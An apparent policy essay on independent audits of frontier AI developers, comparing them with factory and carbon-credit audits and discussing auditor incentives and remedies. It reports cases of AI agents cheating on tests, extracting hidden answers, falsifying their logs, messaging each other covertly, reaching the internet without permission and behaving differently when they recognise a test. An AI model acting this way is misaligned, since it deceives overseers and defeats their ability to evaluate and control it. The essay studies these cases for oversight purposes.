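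### Scarce evaluators with little bargaining power

Some evaluators told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they had only days to study a model before release, down from weeks. Several testers often share one connection to the model, with capped use, so they run out of queries before they finish. Evaluators' scarcity should let them refuse such terms, since a developer that rejects METR's terms has few alternatives of similar standing.

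Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to companies granting access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. A shortage of qualified evaluators gives them bargaining power only if developers must be audited and cannot use less qualified auditors instead.

The Accord does not meet the second condition because it sets no qualifications for auditors. The signatories had three months between the signing and the 31 December deadline, too little time to train new auditors, but a company that accepts a weak auditor will not face a shortage.

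The EU's Code of Practice has an exemption for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Without it, they would have to hire whoever was available. Brundage and colleagues warn that asking for more audits than the field can supply "encourages corner-cutting". The exemption is a sensible response to that danger, but it also weakens an evaluator's power to refuse.

Suppose a developer offers five days with a finished model, and every qualified evaluator declines because the work needs five weeks. The developer can then record that it searched and found nobody. But the Code requires adequate access, information and time, as AVERI notes in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), so making such an offer should not count as a genuine search. The EU's AI Office would have to examine the terms the developer offered as well as the number of evaluators it approached.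 Otherwise, the evaluators' refusal to do an inadequate audit would excuse the developer from having any audit.

Illinois allowed more time to prepare, almost 18 months. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and from 1 January 2028 developers with more than \$500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. An organisation that grew at METR's past rate would add at most about 70% to its staff over that period. This might be enough for narrow audits of a few developers, but not nearly enough to place a resident team of 25 at each.

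Fear of lawsuits could also reduce the number of auditors willing to examine the most dangerous systems. A developer whose shares fell after a critical report might sue a small evaluator for far more than the evaluator's fee. Brundage and colleagues expect some auditors to refuse the riskiest work for this reason. They suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but only if victims would still have someone to sue.

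### Who could fill the gap

Large professional firms can grow fastest, and they already dominate the platform audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. Most of those audits checked paperwork where the law required attention to risks to society. A law that requires an AI audit without defining its depth could lead to the same kind of audit.

Large firms can absorb the loss of an AI client, pay for security and insure themselves against lawsuits, but many also sell advice. According to Tech Policy Press, Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. A firm that helps businesses install a developer's models would have a similar reason to avoid offending that developer, even if the audit itself earned it little.

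Brundage and colleagues propose pairing the large firms with specialists, under a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit. Brundage told Kahn that such a "dream team" might include people from an audit firm, a cybersecurity company, an AI safety non-profit and a university. Terzis and colleagues fear that subcontracting and tight timelines will weaken ambitious methods. Ali Enterprises illustrates the risk of subcontracting, because RINA issued the certificate although a local subcontractor had done the inspections. In AI, the specialists would probably be more competent than the lead auditor, so the danger would be that the lead auditor softens or misunderstands findings it cannot check itself.

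Commercial testers may enter too. Tech Policy Press recommends the model of Germany's TÜV associations, which began after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. More than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. An inspector that also insures a boiler has the right incentive, because it loses money if it passes a faulty one. But a firm's arrangements can change as it grows. TÜV Rheinland praised the construction of the Rana Plaza building, and Verra suspended TÜV Nord Cert over the Chinese rice projects.

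Universities have the largest untapped supply of potential auditors. Brundage and colleagues want to train graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors to work on audits, since many already have the technical skills and might welcome the income. They would need time to learn how companies hide problems, which a computer science degree does not teach. Some of the students will also later want jobs at the developers.

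Accreditation could keep out unqualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further certificates in subjects such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. People without a certificate could still help in limited roles. CNBC reports that California's governor signed two bills in September, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state register of AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would have the government license similar organisations to test whether developers meet safety criteria.

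Past certification audits suggest that licensing auditors is a modest safeguard. A licence requirement would have excluded RINA's subcontractor at Ali Enterprises, but Gujarat's certified auditors still reported invented readings. Strict accreditation would make AI auditors scarcer for a while. The shortage would strengthen their position with a developer that could not legally avoid an audit, but under the EU Code it could also make it easier for a developer to say it had found nobody qualified.

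### Letting AI do the work

AI tools can help a small workforce do more. METR and Redwood Research relied on AI agents to read most of the records in their Hugging Face inquiry. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR has also released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of tests, for others to use, including at least one government unit. Evaluators who use Hawk don't have to build their own software before they start testing. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to automate their procedures wherever they can, so that others can repeat them.

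Software does not remove every cost, however. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that a client had asked it for a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity test. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would need to buy information about software flaws that nobody has made public, at \$50,000 to \$100,000 per flaw. Information about six flaws would cost as much as an AAL-1 audit, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate.

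The same tools also make a careless audit cheaper. An auditor could give a model the developer's documents, ask for a report and sign the result, which would be a fluent summary of what the developer had already said. The customer might not notice, much as factory buyers could not tell a half-day visit from a thorough one.

### Would growth bring back price competition?

Auditors are unlikely to compete hard on price for work from the largest developers. At the estimated \$300,000–\$600,000, an AAL-1 audit would cost a developer with \$500 million in revenue about 0.1% of that revenue, so the developer has little reason to choose the cheapest auditor. It has good reason to choose a fast one. Two weeks of its revenue is about \$19 million, so a launch delay that lost it 5% of that amount would cost more than the audit. Auditors would therefore be more tempted to offer quick results, a narrow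 scope and discretion than a discount. The effect on the audit could be much the same as in factories, where lower fees left auditors less time.

A real price war is more plausible if governments extend audits to the many businesses that build products on these models. For comparison, Terzis and colleagues report that the British government expected 25,000 firms to fall under many of the duties in its Online Safety Act, though most of those duties do not involve outside audits. With that many small clients, each wanting only a pass, AI auditing would start to resemble factory auditing. Investors already expect a commercial market, since Vals AI, a company that tests models on industry tasks, has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced \$40 million in new funding in August.

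Outsiders could spot the problem early by comparing fees with the cost of doing the work, as the Gujarat researchers did. If auditors began to sell AAL-1 audits for \$50,000, either the estimate of Brundage and colleagues was far too high or the auditors were leaving something out, though better tools might explain part of a fall in fees. Giving two teams the same evidence and comparing their conclusions would help show whether auditors were skipping work, because a team that had done so would probably miss things the other found. Brundage and colleagues propose this test and want public reports on the field's capacity at least every quarter.

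It would also be useful to know how many staff-days each audit takes, what share of each team is experienced, and which auditors lose clients after critical reports. The Accord does not require anyone to publish this information. The summaries that Illinois requires will help only if developers include how long the auditors spent and what they charged.

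## Could anyone show that an AI audit was wrong?

Staff-days and fees indicate how hard an auditor tried, but not whether the auditor's conclusion was correct. Showing that a conclusion was false requires ground truth, meaning facts to compare it against. The amount of ground truth available varies widely among the older fields, and also among the claims that auditors make about AI.

### Ground truth in the older fields

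Safety is the easiest part of a factory audit to check. A second inspector can count the fire exits, try the doors and compare what they find with the first report. Pay is harder to check because managers may keep two sets of books, and harassment is harder still because inspectors depend on what workers are willing to say. In all three cases, though, somebody at the factory knows the truth.

Logging also leaves evidence. Satellites can show where trees have disappeared, and laboratories can test a wood sample for its species and sometimes for the region where it grew. Environmental agents in Brazil combine satellite images with site inspections to trace illegal timber, according to Mongabay. Legal and illegal felling can look the same from above, so investigators also need to check the permits.

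Carbon projects have some facts of this kind, such as the area of the rice fields that Verra's reviewers compared with satellite data. But the number of credits also depends on a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the project. For a project that protects a forest, the calculation is roughly

credits = (baseline loss − observed loss) × tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare

Suppose the developer predicts a loss of 100 hectares without the project, and satellite images show that people cleared 50. The project earns credits for saving 50 hectares, or 20,000 tonnes at 400 tonnes per hectare. If the right baseline was 60 hectares, the project saved only 10 hectares, or 4,000 tonnes, and four out of five credits represent no avoided emissions.

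The developer's baseline was two-thirds too high, which made the credits five times what they should have been. If people had cleared only 20 hectares, the same mistake would have doubled the credits. Baseline errors therefore distort credits most, in proportion, for projects that prevent the least clearing.

An auditor can check the 50 hectares and, with some fieldwork, the 400 tonnes. Nobody can observe the 100 hectares, because the project went ahead. Researchers can look at similar forests without a project, and if those lost about 60 hectares each, the developer's figure looks doubtful. The developer can reply that its forest was closer to a road. This explanation is less convincing across hundreds of projects, since most forests cannot be under unusual threat. Research on many projects can show that credits are inflated on average without showing which auditor made a mistake.

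### Where claims about AI fall

The table ranks six claims from the easiest to the hardest to prove wrong.

| Claim | What could show it was wrong | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| **The factory's exits are open** | A second visit | Managers can unlock them for the day |
| **The company logged only where it had permission** | Satellite images, wood samples and permits | Forged or missing papers |
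| **The developer's monitoring covers every internal use of its models** | Logs and system settings | The developer holds them |
| **The model cannot do a certain dangerous task** | One successful attempt | Failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough |
| **The project saved 20,000 tonnes** | Comparison with similar forests | Nobody can observe the baseline |
| **The model will not cause a catastrophe** | A catastrophe | Even a dangerous model may not cause one for years |

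Claims about security and monitoring controls can be checked much as claims about factory exits can. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's document, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, automated filters for dangerous content, that it had not noticed earlier. The gap made its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons look too favourable. The company's records could settle whether such a gap existed, but only if someone checked, and nobody found this one for eleven months.

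It is easier to check whether a control is switched on than whether it is good enough. A tester can prove that a monitoring system has a weakness by bypassing it, but a failed attempt doesn't rule out weaknesses, since a better tester or a more capable model might succeed.

Claims about capabilities are in the middle for the same reason. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do it, but if it fails, the auditor has to judge whether the model lacked the ability or the testers lacked the time, tools or right instructions.

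A claim that a model will not cause a catastrophe is about as hard to check as a carbon baseline. Suppose an auditor puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year and the true chance is 5%. There is still a 95% chance that the year passes without one, and the auditor will seem to have been right. Even if the auditor makes the same mistake about ten models, there is a 60% chance that none of them causes a catastrophe that year.

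A mistaken AI audit would be easier to detect than a mistaken carbon audit in one way, because a catastrophe would be visible, whereas no event reveals a carbon project's true baseline. But researchers can compare thousands of carbon projects with many unprotected forests, and they would have nothing similar for a new AI model that one company built and released worldwide.

thezvi lists four claims that Apollo Research will test at OpenAI, and they also vary in how easily someone could show they were wrong. The claim that models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them is about the past, and logs could contradict it. To test whether OpenAI could detect a model reasoning about subversion, Apollo could plant examples and count how many OpenAI catches. The claim that strong tests do not bring out subversion depends on how strong the tests are. The claim that training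 did not give the model an incentive to subvert its controls is probably the hardest to check, because Apollo would have to infer causes from training records.

### Why a test may not predict behaviour

Even a capability test, which looks like a simple measurement, can fail to predict what a model will do. There is also no agreed pass mark. A building code can give the minimum width of an exit, but AI developers write their own thresholds, often in terms open to interpretation.

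METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. A developer and its reviewer can therefore reach different conclusions from much the same evidence without either being demonstrably wrong.

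The tests are also becoming too easy. According to rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning the model does so well that they can no longer show how much better it is than the previous one. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

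Test results depend on how much effort the testers put in. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model but received four. AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. If testers had a 10% chance each day of finding a way to bring out a dangerous skill, they would find it in four days about 34% of the time and in 20 days about 88% of the time. If someone discovered the skill later, a four-day report that testers had not found it would still be true.

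The scoring matters too. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on what it did with those attempts:

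- Counting them as failures gave about 11.3 hours.
- Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It judged from other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other models. If someone later found that Sol could do 100-hour tasks, they would have trouble showing that METR had been wrong, because METR had allowed for almost any result.

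Models also change after the test. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists changes that could justify retesting, including model updates, fine-tuning (further training for a particular use), and new tools such as web search. Other people's research can also reveal abilities a model already had. Brundage and colleagues expect a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions no longer apply. Without such conditions, an auditor can explain almost any later failure by saying the system had changed.

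The last reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, which Apollo Research has cited in its case for deeper access. In a November 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) put the rate of awareness at 1–2% for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. He also reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it, so awareness was hiding some of the harm.

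A recognition rate of 20% would distort a test only slightly. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it does not suspect a test, and in 1% when it does. If it recognises one test in five, testers will see misbehaviour in about 8% of cases. If it recognises nine in ten, they will see it in about 2%, and the model will look far safer than it is. The true recognition rate may also be higher than the measured one if researchers can count only cases in which a model states its suspicion.

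Evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem is growing, although the measures differ. METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that models had become so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching. METR and Redwood Research examined the records of about 1,300 agents after the Hugging Face incident and found that at least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions to fool the program they thought would grade their work.

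Factories behave better on the day of an announced audit, and a model that recognises a test may do the same. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident cheated because they knew they were being tested. Awareness of a test can therefore bias the result in either direction, and the tester cannot always know which.

Evaluators still see value in testing. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much about behaviour outside the tested settings, but he also thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. That finding is useful, and somebody could overturn it by finding one current model that cheats for that reason.

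### What earlier testing had covered

The Hugging Face incident is the best chance so far to compare assessments of AI systems with what the systems then did. The attack happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off to see what the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never intended to release.

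METR's pilot assessment of four companies in February and March had come closest to predicting trouble. METR concluded that agents inside those companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially in the following months. The events of July partly fit that forecast, since the agents spent days doing things that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. But METR did not specify a company or date, and it could not have tested the models behind the incident because OpenAI did not begin training them until May and June.

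METR's later report on its test of GPT-5.6 Sol was dated 26 June, about two weeks before the break-in. It listed access to Sol, which took part in the incident, but not to the research model that drove it. METR focused more on what Sol could do than on whether it would misbehave. It did notice that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and considered it "a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment" that the company's monitoring of internal use had found such incidents.

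OpenAI's monitoring picked up early signs of the attack on Hugging Face, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, the day after METR's report. Staff linked the alert to the hacking test and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After an outage in early July, they took the affected system offline, fixed some weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July. On 19 July OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems, and the next day it linked this to the attack, which Hugging Face had made public on 16 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

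In hindsight, METR's reassurance looks too optimistic, but a fair critic could not easily call it false. METR took comfort from a monitoring system that failed to prevent a serious incident a few weeks later. However, its reasoning was about whether OpenAI would notice a model that systematically sought power or faked good intentions. The July agents were mostly trying to pass a test, and the monitors had raised the alarm. METR also wrote that outsiders could not confirm its reassurance without deep access to internal systems, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

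OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its public safety report on the model family, is dated 9 July, after agents had reached the internet. OpenAI treated the three released models, including Sol, as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, and described the safeguards it had built for the launch. These statements may all be correct, but they did not cover the internal research model, which METR estimates ran about 95% of the agents in the attack.

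### What six days on site could establish

The investigators from METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to examine seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions and whether the test's design had contributed. They had no mandate to look into what an auditor's readers would most want to know: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective.

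Within those limits, METR had extensive evidence. OpenAI provided about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and the records of some 1,300 agents, including their written reasoning. METR could check how complete these records were, whereas a carbon auditor can't make a similar check on a baseline. It picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, and concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

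The test's design clearly contributed to the cheating, because agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found other agents doing the same. The test's creators estimate that about 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the way the task requires. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

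Some of the remaining gaps came from what OpenAI could or would provide. The investigators could not question the research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for each dataset. They did speak with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

Other gaps came from the amount of material. Many of the records were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text). AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the humans could only spot-check. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often took the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist and one of the investigators, wrote that the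 reading agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted in Mother Jones.

Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that the agents reading the records had lied, perhaps out of sympathy with the agents they were reading about, though it noticed no case of this. METR was like a factory auditor who has to use the factory's foremen as interpreters. But it judged that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

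The findings are therefore firm on what happened and weaker on why. Another team could check both if OpenAI gave it the same records.

### A low chance of exposure

In the incentive condition, r × V > q × L, q is the chance that somebody exposes a false report. For that to happen with an AI audit, something has to go visibly wrong, outsiders have to see evidence connecting it to what the auditor examined, and they have to rule out innocent explanations, such as a change to the model after the audit.

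Suppose, for illustration, that these chances are 20%, 50% and 20%, which makes their product, q, 2%. If an adverse report adds a 50% chance of losing the client, lying costs the auditor less on average than honesty unless exposure would cost it more than 25 times what the client is worth. The auditor with six equal clients in the earlier example could lose only five times that amount, so its reputation would not be enough to keep it honest.

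The result depends as much on r, the added chance of losing the client, as on q. If r were 5%, as it may be for a well-known evaluator such as METR, exposure would need to cost only 2.5 times the client's value. Developers that keep working with their critics therefore partly make up for the weakness of reputation as a deterrent, but this doesn't help an evaluator whose client would drop it after a harsh report.

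The ambiguity also affects auditors who try to be honest. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained and can learn from mistakes. An evaluator who underestimates or exaggerates a small risk of catastrophe will probably never find out, and can go on for years believing they are good at the job. Donors who reward alarming findings and developers who prefer reassuring ones could each influence evaluators without anybody noticing the resulting errors.

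Narrow evidence gives an auditor another defence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no redactions. Reviewers who see only this kind of evidence can check whether a conclusion follows from it, but not whether the evidence itself is true. If it later turned out to be false, they could fairly say that nobody had shown them anything else. The terms of this review predate the wider access that Anthropic announced in October.

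### Incidents and logs

AI systems leave better records for auditors than carbon projects do. Carbon auditors cannot observe what would have happened to the same forest without the project. AI developers can log what an agent did and often what it wrote while deciding to do it, and they can keep a copy of the model and rerun the same test. If the developer has kept the model, an evaluator's negative finding could therefore be checked years later with better methods.

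A developer's claims about what would have happened are also easier to test than a carbon baseline. OpenAI argues in its technical report that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the July activity as unsafe. An evaluator with the agents' records could test this by running them through those safeguards and counting how many are flagged.

Even incidents that do little damage provide evidence for checking an audit, so nobody has to wait for a catastrophe. If an auditor approves a developer's controls and agents get past them ten times in the next three months, the auditor owes an explanation. METR's February–March assessment documented 44 incidents of agents cheating or overstepping their instructions, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. In November, California's lawsuit against OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack just one of 80 incidents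 that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports.

The two counts are not comparable. METR described incidents at several companies, while California's allegations concern one, and neither count includes unrecorded incidents. Without a shared definition, a company that looks hard for incidents will also seem more dangerous than one that does not. According to The Decoder, METR has asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. Such logs would raise q for every auditor who had approved the controls involved.

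Logs can be unreliable, though, since agents in the July incident falsified parts of theirs. METR found only small, easily spotted tests, but it could not rule out more skilful falsification. A factory's second set of books is also meant to mislead auditors, but here the system being audited falsified some of the records without the company's knowledge.

The larger obstacle is that the developer holds the records. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the researchers could share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. It had the right to remove any non-public information, although its October announcement described only narrow categories. Anthropic said it did not want confidential information to help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable,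 since an account of how AI speeds up research at one company could help its rivals do the same.

METR could say publicly that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. It added that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that is hidden and ambiguous. A reporter who doubted the Indian light-bulb project, by contrast, could open its file and see how little it contained.

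## Which remedies from the older audits would work for AI?

Remedies for bad audits can change the incentive condition, r × V > q × L. They can lower r, the added chance of losing the client, or raise q, the chance of exposure, or L, the loss that follows exposure. Some also give an honest auditor better evidence. A factory safety scheme in Bangladesh combined most of these remedies and got thousands of hazards repaired. New York City's law on hiring software included few of them.

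### The Bangladesh Accord

Before Rana Plaza collapsed, labour groups had spent about two years asking clothing brands to sign a binding safety agreement for Bangladesh. Only PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, and the German retailer Tchibo signed. Gap negotiated for months but refused to sign because it would not accept binding commitments, according to Partners for Dignity & Rights (2020). Clean Clothes Campaign reports that Gap announced in October 2012 that it would rely on its own factory monitoring instead.

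The building collapsed six months later. In May 2013 brands and unions signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a five-year contract with these main terms:

- **Choice of inspector.** A committee with equal numbers of union and company members, chaired by the International Labour Organization (the UN's labour agency), appointed a chief safety inspector. The inspector could not work for a brand, union or factory at the same time, and the committee could not interfere with the timing of inspections or the publication of reports.
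- **Payment.** Brands paid in proportion to the volume of clothing they made in Bangladesh, up to \$500,000 a year each.
- **Publication.** The inspector reported to managers and workers' representatives within two weeks, and to the public within six weeks after that at most.
- **Repairs.** Brands had to make their suppliers fix hazards on a fixed schedule, agree prices that made the repairs affordable, and drop any supplier that refused.
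- **Workers' rights.** Workers could complain to the inspector in confidence, and could refuse unsafe work without losing pay.
- **Enforcement.** Either side could take a dispute to binding arbitration, and courts in a brand's home country could enforce the result.

Two global union federations used the contract to win a \$2.3 million settlement from a multinational apparel company in January 2018, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Five years after Rana Plaza, the need for the Bangladesh Accord persists*. Bangladesh Accord's *Accord Quarterly Aggregate Report May 2017* (2017) reports 1,524 inspected factories and 71 that brands had to stop using. The scheme employed more than 200 people, including 87 structural, electrical and fire engineers, according to IndustriALL, one of the two federations.

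*Accord Update* (Nova and Gutierrez, 2018) lists progress on 85% of 86,000 high-risk hazards among the scheme's achievements. A local body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections in 2020. Its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) covers 156,325 hazards at 1,773 factories up to June 2026. Inspectors had confirmed repairs to 81% of the hazards. The figure is 88% if it includes repairs that factories had reported but nobody had yet checked. The 2018 figure also counted unchecked repairs, so 88% is the fairer comparison.

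By early 2018, only 14% of 754 factories in a government programme had fixed more than half of their problems, according to Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved*, while factories under the Bangladesh Accord had together fixed about 84% of theirs. For a rough comparison, if each Accord factory had the same number of problems, at least 68% of them must have fixed more than half. But the factories in the government programme had no signatory brand to help with costs or threaten to leave, so the gap reflects the brands' influence as well as the quality of inspection.

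Devex also reports that factories in the Alliance, a parallel scheme that North American retailers set up and that unions were not party to, had fixed 90% of their problems. The unions' right to take brands to arbitration was therefore probably not essential for repairs. Both schemes had buyers that sent in safety engineers and dropped suppliers that refused to repair. Binding terms may matter more for keeping brands in a scheme once public attention fades.

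The Bangladesh Accord also had a gap in its scope, because its 2013 text required factories to meet building, fire and electrical standards but did not mention boilers. In 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory the Accord had inspected. Inspectors now check boilers, and by June 2026 they had found critical defects in 641 of them, all of which were repaired or shut down.

Frontier AI lacks several of the conditions that made this possible. The brands paid for inspections of other companies, whereas an AI developer would pay for its own inspection. A brand could replace a factory, but few customers can do without a leading model. Unions signed on the workers' behalf, but no comparable group represents the people an AI system might harm. The engineers could apply building standards, while AI developers still write many of their own standards.

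AI developers could still copy the contract. A handful of companies could agree on one far more easily than 220 brands did, and without waiting for a legislature. They could promise access and publication to a body in which customers, employees and public-interest groups vote, and agree to arbitration if they break the promise. The White House Accord has no such terms. But Gap's refusal to sign suggests that companies may prefer promises they can withdraw, and most brands signed only after more than a thousand people had died.

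### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen applicants or choose whom to promote. An independent auditor must test the software for bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If the software advances 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 calls for a closer look. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the software.

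For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found published audits for 18 and notices to candidates for 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites other research that found 19 published audits in the first six months.

These counts do not show how many employers broke the law, because the law applies only if software replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so two companies could use the same software and have different legal duties because one says its managers give the score less weight. The students call this "null compliance", meaning an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

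The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, then examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency.

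Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* gives the same numbers of companies and violations. It adds that the agency took the 32 companies from outsiders' lists of employers with published audits. The agency's review therefore left out employers that had published nothing. One test caller was told to complain to the employer.

*Null Compliance* says the law gives the agency no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller found that the agency had this power and rarely used it. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look into why it received so few complaints.

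An AI audit law can avoid some of this. Illinois ties its requirement to \$500 million in annual revenue, which is harder to dispute than how much weight a manager gives a score. Such a threshold would miss a company that develops a powerful model but sells little. But because there are only a few frontier developers, a regulator could ask each one why it has not published an audit.

The law also needs to specify the auditor's access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules let the auditor or a standards body decide how auditors access the algorithm and what evidence they collect. Employers usually rent the software, so their auditors often cannot see the vendor's code or training data. A frontier developer has its own code and training data, so an auditor's access would depend on the developer's willingness to share them.

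### What each remedy changes

| Remedy | Effect on the incentive condition | Main obstacle in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone else assigns the auditor and pools the fees** | Lowers r | The developer may still control access |
| **A second team repeats the audit** | Raises q | Few evaluators, and some conclusions that no repeat can test |
| **A public body oversees auditors** | Raises q and L | Expelling one evaluator removes much of the field |
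| **Victims can sue the auditor** | Raises L | Harm is hard to trace, and evaluators have little money |
| **The law requires publication** | Raises q | Trade secrets and dangerous details |
| **Employees can speak to auditors safely** | Raises q | Few people know any one fact, so the company can guess who spoke |
| **Insurers pay the auditor** | Moves V to a payer that loses from a false report | The worst losses are too rare and large to price |

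### Assigning auditors and pooling fees

In a pooled system, companies pay into a common fund and another body chooses the auditor. Random assignment and central payment were among the reforms that together made auditors in Gujarat more honest. Brands in the Bangladesh Accord also paid into a common fund and did not choose the inspectors.

Raising the money for AI audits should be fairly easy. A levy of 0.05% of revenue would raise \$5 million a year from a developer with \$10 billion in revenue, which Brundage and colleagues estimate is enough for a deep audit. It would raise only \$250,000 from a developer with \$500 million in revenue, less than they estimate the shallowest audit would cost. The fund would therefore need to spend some of the larger companies' money on auditing smaller ones.

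Assigning evaluators will not bring r close to zero if the developer can still show a critical evaluator fewer documents. The body that assigns evaluators therefore has to set the terms of access too, and the law has to make developers follow them. If a company withholds evidence without good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw adverse inferences, as financial auditing standards allow.

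A fixed term might suit a small field better than an annual draw. If an evaluator must leave a developer after three years, it has no renewal to lose by writing a harsh report. However, each new team must learn the company's systems from scratch, which wastes scarce expertise. Purely random assignment would also waste expertise, since a specialist in biological weapons may be little use in judging a monitoring system. Stein and colleagues suggest that a public body appoint firms from a pool according to their expertise.

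The body that assigns evaluators also needs to be independent of developers. Brundage and colleagues mention an industry body as one possible administrator of a levy, but the developers running it could favour lenient evaluators for every developer. In Bangladesh, the unions' equal share of the seats guarded against this.

### Repeating audits

A second team raises q, the chance that a false report is exposed, if the auditor cannot tell in advance which conclusions the team will check. If the team repeats a share f of audits and detects a false report with probability d, it adds roughly f × d to q. In the earlier example, an auditor with six equal clients would stay honest only if q was at least 10%. Repeating a third of the audits and detecting 60% of the false reports among them would raise q to about 20%, which is enough if an exposed auditor would lose its other clients.

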